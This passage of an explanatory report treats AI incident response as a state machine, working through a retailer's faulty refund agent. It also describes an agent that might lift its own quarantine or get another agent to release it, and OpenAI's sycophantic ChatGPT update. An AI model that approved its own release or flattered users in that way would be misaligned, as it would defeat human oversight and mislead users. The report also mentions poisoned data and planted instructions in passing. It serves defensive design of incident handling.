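# Incident Lifecycles for AI Systems: Detection, Containment, Quarantine, Verification, Review and Closure

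## What an AI incident is and where incident lifecycles come from

An AI incident is an event in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system causes harm. Some definitions also include near misses, which are events that could have caused harm but did not. In both cases, someone has to notice the event, stop it, find out what went wrong, repair the system and eventually close the incident. Organisations that prepare for incidents set out these steps as an incident lifecycle, which describes the phases from first suspicion to closure. Current guidance on AI incidents takes its lifecycles largely from computer security, a field with long experience of intruders, malicious software and stolen data, but less experience of systems that cause harm while using their own credentials.

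Suppose a retailer lets an AI agent handle refund requests. An agent is a program that can take actions such as making payments, and this one is built on a language model. The agent starts paying refunds into the wrong customers' accounts. Nobody has broken in, and the agent has permission to make every payment. Whether security procedures suit an event like this depends partly on how one defines an incident, and the people who keep records of AI incidents disagree on the definition.

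### Harm and near harm

One much-used definition comes from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body of mostly wealthy democracies. Perset and Aranda (2024), in *Defining AI Incidents and Related Terms*, reserve the word "incident" for events in which harm has actually occurred. An AI system's development, use or malfunction must lead, directly or indirectly, to one of four kinds of harm:

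- injury or harm to people's health;
- disruption of critical infrastructure;
- violation of human rights, or breach of laws that protect fundamental, labour or intellectual property rights;
- harm to property, communities or the environment.

Financial loss falls under property, so the misdirected refunds qualify as an AI incident. Perset and Aranda add two higher grades. A serious AI incident involves harm such as a death or an irreversible disruption of infrastructure, and an AI disaster may exceed a community's capacity to cope with its own resources.

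They call an event that could plausibly lead to one of these harms an AI hazard, and they explicitly include near misses. The OECD's *Name it to tame it* argues that potential harm is a risk, which combines probability and severity, while actual harm is a risk that has materialised. The distinction is clear, but it makes "hazard" a very wide category, because it also includes flaws of design or training that have not yet produced any event. A near miss, which has a date, a place and usually a trail of logs, is therefore classed with a weakness that somebody has only noticed.

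The AI Incident Database, a public archive of such events, uses a different definition. *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database* (Atherton and McGregor, 2026) defines an incident as any alleged harm or near harm to people, property or the environment in which an AI system played an important part. The definition includes the word "alleged" because the editors work from public reports and do not rule on whether each claim is true. To decide whether an AI system played an important part, they ask whether the same harm would probably have happened in much the same way without it.

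A near harm requires a chain of events that could readily have ended in harm, and something outside the system must have interrupted it. A built-in safeguard that works as designed does not count as outside the system. The editors treat it as a near harm if a robot behaves dangerously until a nearby worker cuts the power, but usually not if the robot detects its own abnormal movement and shuts down.

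An attempted fraud at the carmaker Ferrari in July 2024 counts as an incident under only one of these definitions. A caller used a cloned voice to impersonate the chief executive, Benedetto Vigna, and pressed another executive about a secret deal. Fortune (2024) reported that the executive noticed slight mechanical intonations and asked the caller to name a book Vigna had recommended to him a few days earlier. The call ended abruptly, and Ferrari opened an internal investigation. The attempt is *Incident 966* in the AI Incident Database and fits its rule, because the fraud was under way when a suspicious human stopped it. Under the OECD's definition, the attempt is a near miss and therefore a hazard, because none of the four harms occurred.

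The OECD's own monitor of news reports makes this less clear. Its entry *Ferrari Executive Thwarts Deepfake Scam Attempt* (2024) includes a machine-written explanation that classes the event as an AI incident because of "attempted harm", a category that is not in the definition. According to the OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*, language models sort the news into incidents, hazards and unrelated events, and the OECD does not present the monitor's contents as its official view. The event was a clear near miss, so the incident label looks like a mistake unless the deception itself counts as a harm.

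If the retailer's agent sends money to a stranger's account and the customer is left out of pocket, both definitions count this as an incident. If a clerk at an outside bank spots the mismatch and stops the transfer, the database's definition counts it as a near harm, and therefore an incident, while the OECD's counts it as a hazard. If a check inside the agent's payment tool rejects the transfer, it could still be a hazard under the OECD's wording, but the database would usually record no incident. The case is harder to classify if an employee who approves refunds for the retailer stops the transfer. Atherton and McGregor allow that human operators and workflows can be parts of an AI system, so that employee might count as a built-in safeguard.

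It is still unsettled whether an AI incident must involve actual harm, and several works have had to choose a definition. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) found no consensus definition as of July 2025, and its working definition covers both harm events and near misses. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) still lists the treatment of unrealised harm as an open problem. It notes that most definitions written for policy are based on realised harm, while several incident collections also include potential harm. Laws that require companies to report incidents use even narrower categories. The paper also notes that mature high-risk industries collect near misses systematically, while AI has no widely adopted equivalent.

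That last point is the best argument for the broader definition, at least inside an organisation, because a near miss can expose the same fault as a harmful event with much less harm. There is also a practical argument. When the first complaint about a refund arrives, the retailer's staff cannot know whether they have one clerical error, a near miss or two hundred customers who have lost money. They have to start responding before they can apply either definition, so a lifecycle has to begin when someone suspects a problem and leave classification for later.

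### The cycle that computer security built

The *Computer Security Incident Handling Guide* is the standard account of incident handling in computer security. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published Revision 2 of the guide, Special Publication 800-61, in August 2012. It divides incident handling into four phases.

1. Preparation. The organisation trains a response team, gathers its tools, and uses risk assessments to choose controls that keep the number of incidents down.
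2. Detection and analysis. Staff find signs of a breach and work out what they are dealing with.
3. Containment, eradication and recovery. The team limits the damage, removes the cause and restores the affected systems.
4. Post-incident activity. The organisation reports on the cause and cost of the incident and on the steps it should take to prevent another.

People draw the four phases as a circle because the lessons of the last phase feed into the next round of preparation. Teams also return to earlier phases within a single incident. A team removing malicious software from one machine will often go back to detection to check other machines for the same infection, then resume the removal.

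The SANS Institute, a security training organisation, teaches six phases, known by their initials as PICERL: preparation, identification, containment, eradication, recovery and lessons learned. The content is nearly the same as NIST's, but SANS splits NIST's third phase into containment, eradication and recovery. This is useful for AI systems, where stopping the harm, removing its cause and putting the system back to work can be three separate problems. The retailer can switch off its agent's payment tool immediately and still not know why the refunds went wrong.

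Revision 3 of the NIST guide came out in April 2025 and dropped the stand-alone cycle. *Incident Response Recommendations and Considerations for Cybersecurity Risk Management* (Nelson, Rekhi and colleagues, 2025) replaced it with the six functions of the Cybersecurity Framework 2.0, NIST's general scheme for managing cyber risk. Govern, Identify and Protect cover policy, knowledge of one's own risks, and safeguards. The new model treats this preparation as everyday work that supports incident response. Detect, Respond and Recover make up the response itself. A category called Improvement, formally part of Identify, collects lessons from every function and sends them back to all of them.

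Nelson and colleagues attribute the change to a shift in the incidents themselves. At the time of the earlier guide, they write, incidents were relatively rare and mostly narrow in scope, and a team usually finished response and recovery within a day or two, so it made sense for a separate group of specialists to work through a separate cycle. Now incidents are frequent and far more damaging, and recovery often takes weeks or months. An organisation that saves its lessons for a review after recovery may share them a month after its colleagues needed them. NIST (2024) had already noted at the draft stage that damaging incidents with long recovery periods were increasing.

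The other reason is that the details of incident response change so often, and differ so much between technologies and organisations, that Nelson and colleagues no longer think a single static publication can cover them. Revision 3 therefore gives much less guidance on how to respond to incidents, and refers readers to online resources that NIST can update.

These are good reasons, but they concern tempo and scale and have little to do with AI. Nelson and colleagues list AI, along with privacy and safety, among the other kinds of risk that should inform decisions during a security incident. The change also has a drawback. The six functions describe outcomes that an organisation should achieve, many of them at once and all the time, whereas a person in the middle of an incident mostly wants to know what comes next and what has to be true first. Nelson and colleagues call for criteria for declaring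 an incident and for starting recovery, but each organisation has to write its own. They also advise organisations to use whichever lifecycle model suits them best, so the old phases remain a legitimate choice.

The security definition of "incident" has changed less than the incident lifecycle. Nelson and colleagues take their definition from a 2014 US federal statute. It covers an occurrence that "actually or imminently jeopardizes" information or an information system without lawful authority, as well as violations, or imminent threats of violation, of law, security policy or acceptable-use policy. The word "imminently" means that the definition includes some events that have not yet done damage. The phrase "without lawful authority" fits the refund agent poorly, because the agent had authority for every payment it made. The case could perhaps count as a policy violation, but all seven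 of the guide's examples of an incident, from ransomware to a compromised software vendor, involve an attacker.

### How AI guidance took the cycle over

The *AI Incident Response Framework, V1.0* (2025) applies this material to AI most directly. It comes from the Coalition for Secure AI, an open project under the standards body OASIS. The framework leaves general incident response to NIST and others and concentrates on what is specific to AI. Near the start, it matches the functions of Revision 3 to the closest SANS phases and lists AI tasks for each. The table below gives some of those tasks and adds the phases of Revision 2, using Nelson and colleagues' mapping.

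| Revision 3 function | Revision 2 phase | SANS phase | Examples of AI tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Govern | Preparation | Preparation | Decide who may put a new model into production |
| Identify | Preparation | Preparation | Keep inventories of datasets, models, prompts and dependencies |
| Protect | Preparation | Preparation | Encrypt saved models, restrict access to them, filter inputs and outputs |
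| Detect | Detection and analysis | Identification | Monitor the running system |
| Respond | Containment, eradication and recovery | Containment and eradication | Swap in a safe snapshot, throttle access, revoke leaked keys |
| Recover | Containment, eradication and recovery | Recovery | Rebuild or retrain from a trusted baseline, then test before full return |
| Improvement (part of Identify) | Post-incident activity | Lessons learned | Use incident material in later training, monitoring and playbooks |

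"Identification" in the SANS list is easy to confuse with "Identify" in the NIST framework. The first means noticing that an incident has occurred, and the second means knowing one's assets and risks beforehand. The last row is also a simplification, because Nelson and colleagues attach Improvement to detection and containment as well as to the end of the process.

The coalition's framework uses more than one lifecycle. Its opening table uses the functions of Revision 3, its executive summary gives a five-phase plan that separates containment from eradication and recovery, and its detailed workflow follows the four phases of Revision 2. Revision 3 has no sequence of steps for a team to follow, so authors who want to write one go back to the older guide. The framework also includes material on roles, sample playbooks (prepared instructions for particular kinds of incident), case studies, and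 a technical reference that ranges from a basic language model to agents that retrieve documents.

A more serious difficulty is that the framework narrows what it treats as an incident. The executive summary includes declining accuracy, harmful outputs and biased decisions, none of which needs an attacker. Later sections focus on AI security incidents, and the six sample playbooks and five case studies are all about attacks, such as poisoned training data or malicious instructions hidden in an agent's memory. The retailer would find useful advice on rolling back a model or disabling a tool, but no playbook for an agent that misdirects money without an attacker's involvement.

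The Japanese government's AI Safety Institute starts instead from what responders can see and do. Its *Approach Book for AI Incident Response* (2026) presents a conceptual framework called AI-IRS (AI Incident Response System). The institute argues that preventive work such as safety testing cannot remove every risk from systems whose reasoning is opaque and whose behaviour changes in operation, so organisations should plan on having incidents. It holds that the existing lifecycle "remains valid" for AI but needs new countermeasures within its phases. (It credits the four phases to Revision 3, but they come from Revision 2.) The framework covers only the two middle phases and gives a measure for each.

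Observability belongs to detection and analysis. It is the degree to which people can understand an AI system's state, the basis for its decisions and the flow of data through it. Controllability belongs to containment, eradication and recovery, and is the ability to halt, modify or otherwise control the system's behaviour on purpose. Crossing the two gives a grid of four situations, which the refund agent can fill:

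- Staff can trace each bad refund to the step that picked the wrong account, and can disable that step alone. The institute calls this ideal.
- Staff can watch the refunds go wrong, but only an outside supplier can change or stop the agent. This is limited control.
- Staff can stop the agent but have no record of why it chose those accounts, so they shut down the whole service to be safe. This is limited observation, and the institute gives overly broad shutdowns as its typical cost.
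- Staff can neither see what the agent is doing nor stop it. The institute calls this state unmanaged and rates it the most dangerous.

The grid is a good diagnostic, mainly because an organisation can fill it in before anything has gone wrong. But the evidence behind AI-IRS is thin. The institute illustrates the system's benefits with three invented scenarios, each told once without the system and once with it, and every version with it ends well. Two involve malicious instructions planted in text that the AI reads. The other has no attacker. In it, one company retrains another's model for a third company, labelling errors slip into the data, and nobody can trace them afterwards because the data came from several sources. This scenario is the closest to the retailer's problem and the least like the events the security lifecycle was developed for.

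### Four assumptions

Security responders seldom have to state these four assumptions behind their lifecycle, because the assumptions hold well enough in their usual cases. An AI failure may break any of them.

1. There is an intruder. The examples of Nelson and colleagues all have one, and much of the work of response consists in finding out what that person did and shutting them out. The refund agent may have gone wrong with no adversary anywhere.
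2. There is a distinct thing to remove. Eradication suits a malicious program or a stolen password, which a team can find and delete or revoke. A model's tendency to confuse two customers may not sit in any one place.
3. A known-good version exists, meaning an earlier version of the system that people believe to be free of the fault and to which they can return it. NIST advised teams in 2012 to have clean installation images ready for this purpose, and the Coalition for Secure AI relies on safe snapshots and trusted baselines. The agent may have had its fault since the day it went live.
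4. A test can be repeated with the same result. Among the aids to verification in the 2012 guide are cryptographic hashes, short fingerprints computed from a file; the same file gives the same fingerprint every time, and almost any alteration gives a different one. An agent built on a language model may send a refund to the right account on one run and to the wrong one on the next, with the same request in front of it.

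## Writing the lifecycle as a state machine

A list of phases gives responders an order of work, but it doesn't specify when a phase ends, who decides that, or what happens if nobody decides. An organisation can settle these points before an incident by writing its lifecycle as a state machine, which is a finite set of states and the permitted moves between them.

In this example, the retailer's refund agent runs as 40 identical instances in parallel, which together make 6,000 refund decisions a day. Normally 0.05% of the decisions, about three a day, send money to the wrong account. After an update, the rate rises to 2%, or 120 a day. Each wrong refund is worth $80, so the faulty agent misdirects $9,600 a day, or $400 an hour if requests arrive evenly around the clock.

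### States, events, guards and invariants

A state describes where an incident stands, and an incident is in exactly one state at a time. An event, such as a complaint, a failed test or an expired deadline, may trigger a move to another state. A transition is a permitted move from one state to another, and the software that holds the incident record can reject any other move.

A guard is a condition that must hold before a transition may happen. For example, an engineer's report that the repair is finished is an event, and the guard is that there must be one identified version to test before the incident moves to verification.

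An invariant is a statement that must stay true in every state the machine can reach, including states reached through sequences of moves that nobody had in mind when writing the guards. Each guard covers only a single move, so a set of guards that look sensible individually can easily let an incident reach a state it should never be in.

### The incident record

The retailer's state machine has ten states, each named for what responders have already established. An incident is "suspected" once a person or an alarm has pointed to a possible problem. It is "declared" once the retailer accepts that it has an incident and names an incident commander, the one person with authority to make decisions during the incident. Responders do the containment work while the incident is in this state. It is "contained" once the harm has stopped, even if nobody knows the cause yet.

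Repair and verification follow, and then the agent runs again under closer monitoring for a fixed time, a state called "restored under watch". The review covers what happened and what should change. Closure is the recorded decision that no work remains, or that a named person accepts the remaining risk. A suspicion can also end as a false alarm, and an incident that has ended can be reopened.

| Move | Evidence required | Who may approve it | Time limit, and what follows if nobody acts |
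|---|---|---|---|
| Suspected → declared | Wrong refunds above the usual rate, or one that nobody can explain | Duty manager | 1 hour; then the incident counts as declared |
| Suspected → false alarm | A specific innocent explanation that agrees with the payment log | Duty manager and a second person | The same hour |
| Declared → contained | Proof that no suspect instance can still pay refunds | Incident commander | 1 hour; then the payment tool goes off for all 40 instances |
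| Contained → under repair | Copies of the suspect version, its memory and its logs, stored out of the agent's reach | Incident commander | 24 hours; then the service owner decides |
| Under repair → under verification | One identified candidate version and a written account of the likely cause | Engineering lead | 7 days; then the service owner extends the limit with reasons or retires the agent |
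| Under verification → under repair | A failed test | Tester | At once |
| Under verification → restored under watch | Passed tests on the exact version that will go live | Service owner, on the report of a tester who did not build the repair | 3 days; then the agent stays out of service and the service owner finds another tester |
| Restored under watch → in review | A completed watch period that met its stated conditions | Incident commander | 14 days; then the watch continues and the service owner decides |
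| In review → closed | No quarantined system, no unfinished reporting duty, and every action either complete or covered by a named person's acceptance of the risk | Service owner | 30 days; then a senior executive decides |
| Any later open state → declared | New harm from the same fault | Incident commander, on anyone's report | 1 hour; then the report counts as confirmed |
| Closed or false alarm → reopened | Evidence that ties a later harm to the old record | Duty manager | A search for such evidence every 90 days, and after any matching complaint |
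| Reopened → declared | The old record, with every earlier approval marked as expired | Duty manager | 1 hour; then the incident counts as declared |

The retailer chose these time limits based on the cost of waiting, and a hospital would choose different ones. Before containment, each hour of delay sends another 400 dollars to strangers, so the early limits are short. Once the agent has stopped paying, the main cost is having people handle 6,000 requests a day by hand, which is expensive but leaves time to test a repair properly.

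The last column matters as much as the others because, without a default, missing a deadline would have no effect. Each default takes permissions away from the agent, keeps things as they are or passes the decision to someone more senior, and none puts the agent back to work. *Trust Is Not a Score* (Zabolotnii, 2026) sets the same rule for AI agents in high-risk work: if a required review misses its deadline or has no qualified reviewer, the action waits or stops, and a lack of response never counts as approval.

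### Evidence for a move

In practice, a guard often has a third possible answer besides yes and no. *The Cognitive Continuity Test* (He and Yu, 2026) studies AI agents that keep a memory over long periods. It checks each proposed change to an agent's memory, beliefs or rules against a policy, and the result can be valid, invalid or indeterminate. A change is invalid if any evidence contradicts it, even if other required evidence is missing. It is indeterminate if required evidence is missing and nothing contradicts it.

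The same distinction is useful for incidents. If a tester finds that the repaired refund agent still confuses two customers, the agent goes back for repair. If half the test results have not arrived, the agent stays in its current state and somebody fetches the results. These two cases look the same on a form with only a "passed" box, and staff under pressure may treat missing results as a formality.

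He and Yu also prove that if an authorized change and an unauthorized one leave an agent in exactly the same condition, no test that looks only at that condition can tell them apart, because it receives the same input both times. A dashboard that shows the repaired refund agent running normally therefore cannot show whether the service owner approved its return or somebody changed a setting without approval. The incident record has to keep each move together with its evidence and its approver.

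A guard can be a checklist or a score, and Zabolotnii argues for checklists. He proposes a runtime assurance contract, a set of rules for how evidence changes what an agent may do mid-task. The contract specifies what the agent may do alone, which components may do which work, who reviews and whether they have time, what goes into the record, and which gates are mandatory. Every applicable gate must pass before the agent acts, and an unknown result counts as not passed.

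The alternative is to give each warning sign a weight, add the weights of the signs present, and refuse the action if the total reaches a threshold. Zabolotnii took example weights of 0.45, 0.30 and 0.25 and a threshold of 0.6 from a software vendor's documentation. No single sign can block an action, because even the largest weight is below the threshold. He tested both rules on constructed cases in which a coding agent proposes to write a file. The weighted score let through 56 of the 63 changes that should have been blocked outright, while the checklist let through none.

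The comparison makes the score look worse than it is, because the threshold was badly chosen. Zabolotnii proves that, for yes-or-no warnings that can each occur alone, the score agrees with the checklist on every case if and only if the threshold is no higher than the smallest weight. Any single warning is then enough to refuse. So a score can work as a guard if no good result can make up for a bad one, but it then makes the same decisions as a checklist and needs more arithmetic. For the refund agent, excellent accuracy in testing should not make up for a missing approval.

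Strict guards suit moves that give an agent more freedom, but they would be dangerous on moves that take freedom away, because the retailer would have to prove that something was wrong before it could stop the payments. Soni (2026), in *Falsifiable Release Gates for Self-Improving Systems*, builds this asymmetry into an agent's software, so that the system may tighten its own rules automatically but only a person can loosen them. Similarly, in the retailer's table, an unexplained refund is enough to declare an incident, while the agent's return requires tests, an independent tester and a named approver.

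### Three linked machines

The incident record alone cannot describe the whole situation. Three weeks after the faulty update, the incident may be in review and the repaired agent back at work, while the faulty version and its memory are still in quarantine so an engineer can study them. A regulator may also be waiting for a second report. With a single list of states, the retailer would have to choose which of these facts to record.

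In *Agent Status Protocol (ASP)*, Gosmar, Coin and colleagues (2026) point out that an older agent standard has a lifecycle with only one dimension, so it cannot show an agent as active and degraded at the same time. Separate state machines for separate facts, such as whether an agent is active and whether it is degraded, solve this problem.

| Machine | Copies | States |
|---|---|---|
| Incident record | One for each incident | The ten states above |
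| Operating status | One for each affected system | Normal, restricted, quarantined, retired |
| Reporting duty | One for each duty to inform somebody | Not assessed, owed, first report sent, finished |

A restricted system works with reduced permissions. For example, the refund agent might propose refunds that an employee pays. A quarantined system is isolated and kept intact until someone else releases or retires it. A retired system never returns to service, but its records are kept. A reporting duty is finished when the last required report has been sent, or when somebody has recorded why no report is due.

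Separate machines also need fewer defined states. A single machine covering one affected system and one reporting duty would need a state for each combination, which is 10 × 4 × 4 = 160. If each of the 40 instances can have its own status, the statuses alone have 4⁴⁰ combinations, more than a million billion billion. The three linked machines need 10 + 4 + 4 = 18 defined states, however many systems are involved.

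The links are guards in one machine that refer to another:

- Anyone on duty may restrict or quarantine a system at any time, even while the incident is only suspected.
- No system leaves quarantine for restricted or normal status unless the incident record holds an approval for that exact version.
- The incident cannot close until no affected system is in quarantine and every reporting duty is finished.
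- Each reporting duty has its own clock, which keeps running whatever happens to the incident record.

The retailer also has to decide what counts as one system. *The Agent Operating System (AOS) (2026)* separates an agent's lasting identity from its running instance, so that the agent can restart without losing its authority or history. If staff quarantine one of the 40 instances and the hosting software automatically replaces it with another from the same faulty version, the fault remains in service. When a fault came with an update, staff need to quarantine every instance of that version.

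### Five invariants and how they break

The retailer wants five statements to hold at all times. Each comes with a trace, which is a short sequence of moves that would break the statement if the guards were weaker.

1. No incident closes while one of its systems remains quarantined. In the trace, the closing guard asks only whether the review is over. The repaired agent completes its watch period, the review ends, and the incident closes with the faulty version still in quarantine. There is no longer an open record of why it is there or who is responsible for it. Four months later another team needs a refund agent, finds a copy that seems to be idle, and starts it.

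2. No system lifts its own quarantine. Suppose that release requires a passed health check and that the agent runs the check itself. An instance goes into quarantine, reports that it is healthy, and is back at work within a minute. The report may even be accurate, since an agent can confuse two customers while its software runs perfectly. Indirect routes need blocking as well, because an agent that can file support tickets could request its own release and another AI agent could grant it. Zabolotnii's contract excludes both routes by denying every learned component the power to authorise a consequential action or widen its own limits.

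3. An approval covers one exact version. The service owner approves the repaired agent on Tuesday. On Wednesday an engineer rewrites a line of its instructions to make its messages more polite, and on Thursday the new text goes live under Tuesday's approval. For an AI agent, "version" has to cover the model, the instructions, the tools and the memory, because a change to any of them can change where the money goes. Under Zabolotnii's rule an approval lapses if anything the reviewer saw changes before the action, but it survives if the reviewer merely goes home.

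4. New harm returns any open incident to containment. During the review a customer reports a wrong refund with the same pattern. The support desk sees that the incident is already in review and opens an ordinary ticket, so the agent keeps paying while a meeting discusses last month's cases. In the retailer's machine the incident would go back to "declared". This invariant needs a careful definition of new harm, since the agent made about three wrong refunds a day even before the update. If each of those counted, no incident would ever get past containment. The retailer therefore counts refunds that show the same fault, or a daily number above a stated limit.

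5. No state lacks a time limit. A complaint arrives at six on Friday evening and creates a suspected incident with no deadline. The duty manager reads it at nine on Monday morning. In those 63 hours the agent has sent about 315 refunds to the wrong accounts, worth 25,200 dollars.

### Tests of explicit states

Model checking can test a machine of this size more thoroughly than careful reading can. A program starts from the initial state, follows every permitted move from each state it reaches, and stops when it finds no new states. It checks the invariants in every state.

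Soni applied this method to Antahkarana, an open software system for running AI agents. His model of the rules that govern a single agent has 273 reachable states, and five invariants held in all of them. Among other things, the agent could not use a tool without a permission issued for that action, exceed its budget, or give itself the right to write data. Soni then deliberately broke the model in five ways, and the checker caught every one and returned the shortest sequence of moves leading to each violation. In a related model of 291 states, it took four steps to expose an action that bypassed the controls and eight to expose one that continued after a stop order.

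The broken models are the best part of this work because they show whether the checker can detect failures. A checker with a bug that hides every failure would also report that all the invariants hold, so a clean result means little without this test.

The retailer could do the same. With one system and one reporting duty there are at most 160 combinations to examine, and the search would find a gap in the table above within two moves. While a problem is still only suspected, the duty manager quarantines an instance as a precaution. Two people then accept an innocent explanation, and the record moves to "false alarm". The instance is still in quarantine and no open incident refers to it, which the first invariant should prevent. The guard on closure does not help because the incident never passed through closure, so the retailer needs to put the same guard on the move to "false alarm".

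Soni acknowledges that the search is complete only within a small model, and that the model leaves out the learned parts of the system, which are the parts most likely to behave unexpectedly. He also notes that he wrote the invariants, the broken models and the software. A model can stop matching the software it describes, so he replays recorded runs through it to find mismatches. This problem is worse for incident records, because people can act without recording anything. For example, the record is wrong if it lists an incident as "contained" while the payment log shows refunds still going out.

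Zabolotnii tested whether remembering earlier steps helps. He wrote 18 short traces, each a sequence of updates, checks and approvals ending in a proposed action, and specified the correct decision for each. His full model matched all 18. A stateless version, which applied the same gates to current conditions but ignored earlier steps, matched 12. A version that kept accepting old checks and approvals after something had changed matched 13, and one that assumed a reviewer was always available matched 16. These mistakes correspond to the retailer's third and fifth invariants. Zabolotnii chose the traces to exercise his own rules, so the scores show that the rules do what he intended, but they don't measure how often such situations occur.

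Two of Zabolotnii's other tests are more informative. In one, a language model that had not seen his program wrote 24 episodes containing 72 attempted actions. In two further sessions, a language model labelled the actions from the written policy. His program matched all 72 labels, and so did a separately written program that kept the same information more conventionally. This suggests any benefit comes from keeping track of state, whatever form the record takes.

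For the other test, a model from a different company wrote 124 new cases for the coding gates. The checklist let through 35 of the 79 harmful changes. After Zabolotnii set aside two faults in the test set-up and the cases that the gates were never meant to catch, 16 of 62 still got through. These got through because no warning had gone off, not because the rule for combining warnings was faulty. A guard on the refund agent would fail in the same way if it relied on a payment log that does not flag wrong refunds.

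*Governed Reasoning for Institutional AI* (Seck, 2026) describes a working state machine for human decisions. The system handles cases such as appeals against a health insurer's refusal to pay, and suspends a case when a person needs to review it. The review has nine possible states. It starts as suspended, moves through pending review, assigned and under review, then becomes approved, rejected or timed out, and ends as resumed or terminated. The software checks every move against a table of legal transitions, enforces time limits and records the move in a log that reveals later tampering. An attempt to go straight from "assigned" to "approved" produces an error, whereas a looser system might let it through unnoticed.

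"Timed out" is a separate state here, which is a good idea for incidents too, because it records that nobody decided. There is little evidence on how well the review state machine performs. Seck's whole system decided 10 of 11 test appeals correctly, compared with 6 and 5 for two simpler agent designs, but the systems differed in many ways besides that state machine.

In *STAIR*, Jiang, Huang and colleagues (2026) provide the closest evidence about incident response itself. They built a system in which language models respond to computer attacks using an explicit record of the incident and a set of named stages. On 14 attack cases held back for testing, the full system scored 0.95 out of 1 on a combined measure of recovery, attack suppression, successful actions and continued service. The score fell to 0.83 when they removed the database of past responses, to 0.69 when they also replaced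 the explicit record with plain text and a history of recent actions, and to 0.60 when they removed the stages as well.

The most stripped-down version also stopped after about 7 steps on average, compared with about 19 for the full system, and left much more of the recovery unfinished. Human teams plausibly make the same mistake when nothing reminds them of open items. The test cannot establish this, because the responders were language models, the cases were all attacks, and Jiang and colleagues built the benchmark themselves. Removing the stages also removed the memory and tool limits that went with them, so the last drop is not due to the stage names alone.

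None of these works compares organisations that use explicit states with organisations that do not. They support only the narrower claims that rules about states can be precise enough for a program to check, and that some mistakes are hard to catch without a record of earlier steps. The Friday evening trace suggests that the retailer would lose less money with explicit states, but this is still a matter of judgement.

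### Loops and parallel work

Real incidents do not proceed in order. Responders find the cause before they have contained the harm, or discover a second fault while testing the repair of the first, and several people work on different parts at once. A state machine that forced them through ten states in a fixed order would hinder them, and they would soon stop updating it.

This objection is strong against a straight line but weaker against a state machine, which can have as many backward moves as its designers want. Jiang and colleagues show how to provide these moves without specifying each one. They put their stages in a fixed order: containment, assessment, preservation of evidence, removal of the attacker, hardening and restoration. Before every action, the system uses a language model to judge which of these objectives are still unmet, then works on the earliest one. If new evidence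 shows that the attacker still has access, containment becomes unmet again and the system returns to it, even if nobody foresaw that particular loop.

The retailer can use the same rule and place an incident at the earliest state whose conditions no longer hold. This requires every condition to be reversible. *Incident Response Planning Using a Lightweight Large Language Model with Reduced Hallucination* (Hammar, Alpcan and Lupu, 2025) uses a recovery state that Jiang and colleagues describe as six flags for completed stages. Such flags suit a real incident only if somebody can also unset them.

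The rule also depends on a complete list of objectives, because a state machine can keep an item open only if somebody has listed it. In one run by Jiang and colleagues, the system stopped the attack completely but never audited the settings that control administrator rights, although the case required it. They attribute such omissions to the language model, which has to identify what recovery requires.

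A state machine leaves room for parallel work, because a state limits what people may claim about the incident but mostly not what they work on. An engineer can start looking for the cause of the wrong refunds ten minutes after the incident is declared. The guards prevent her from changing the suspect version before someone has copied it, and from putting a repair into service before someone has tested it. If one component lags far behind the others, the retailer can give it a separate incident record, with its own commander and deadlines, so that it does not delay them.

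Some incidents are too small to need a state machine. The three wrong refunds on an ordinary day, for example, need only a correction and an apology. Jiang and colleagues accept that a fixed playbook may be simpler and cheaper for stable, low-risk, single-step tasks.

Strictness can cause problems in large incidents as well. Zabolotnii warns that rules which block whenever evidence is missing can do harm through delay and denied service. At the retailer, this could affect customers waiting for legitimate refunds. The retailer therefore lets the service owner waive a guard in an emergency, provided that the record shows the name, the reason and when the waiver ends. For example, she could accept a shorter round of tests in the week before Christmas. She cannot waive an invariant, so the agent would still need an approval for the exact version that goes live, and it could not approve itself.

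## Detecting a problem and declaring an incident

The suspicion that leads the retailer to open an incident record may come from an automated monitor, an employee, a bank, an outside researcher, the model's supplier or a customer whose refund never arrived. The Coalition for Secure AI advises organisations to set up channels for internal reports, user complaints and vendor alerts. An agent may also report its own mistakes, but the fault that caused a mistake, such as sending money to the wrong account, can also make the report wrong.

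### Who notices first

Monitors find most failures in ordinary cloud services, but they do less well with generative AI. *An Empirical Study of Production Incidents in Generative AI Cloud Services* (Chen, Yan and colleagues, 2025) compared hundreds of thousands of generative AI incidents at Microsoft with an equal number from other cloud services, using records from June 2020 to February 2024. It identified the generative AI incidents by the service involved or by words such as "GPT" in the incident title. People, including Microsoft's engineers and customers, reported 38.3% of the generative AI incidents and 13.7% of the others.

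Monitors also raised false alarms more often for generative AI, where 11.0% of the incidents they reported were false, compared with 3.8% in other services. Human reports of generative AI incidents were false less often, at 6.6%.

This is partly because nearly half of the generative AI services were still in development or preview, and many of their monitors were adapted from tools for other kinds of service. The 38.3% figure comes from a single company and may be out of date, because monitoring has probably improved since February 2024.

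However, the figure may understate the difficulty for a case like the refund agent. Chen and colleagues examined a smaller set of severe incidents in detail. About 85% were slow service or failed deployments, which a monitor can detect without assessing any answer. Only 14.5% involved invalid output, where the service ran normally but returned something wrong, and users often had to report those. The records also exclude incidents that nobody noticed.

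### Plausible outputs and no intruder

When the refund agent goes wrong, every payment still goes through, every customer gets a confirmation, and the software reports no error. A single wrong refund looks like any of the three mistakes that happen on an ordinary day. People can detect the fault only by comparing payments with orders or counting the mistakes.

There is also no intruder to set off a security alarm. TechTarget's *It's time to update incident response for the AI era* reports a 2026 talk by Craig Porter, an analyst at the research firm Gartner, who warned that many significant AI risks are outside what a company's security team can see. He predicted that internal causes, such as oversharing information or misguided AI behaviour, will account for at least 80% of unauthorised AI transactions, but the article gives no data to support that figure. He also warned that an AI system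 may have made thousands of decisions before anyone investigates, which applies to an agent that makes 6,000 a day.

Sometimes the faulty version even scores better. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes an update that made ChatGPT excessively agreeable, to the point of validating users' doubts and urging impulsive actions. The update did well in OpenAI's tests, and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy and released the update anyway. It finished the rollout on Friday 25 April 2025, recognised the problem by Sunday and began a full rollback on Monday. A single flattering answer can easily pass for a good one, and users may give it a thumbs-up. OpenAI probably noticed the problem so quickly because everyone received the update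 at once.

### Slow detection at Anthropic and OpenAI

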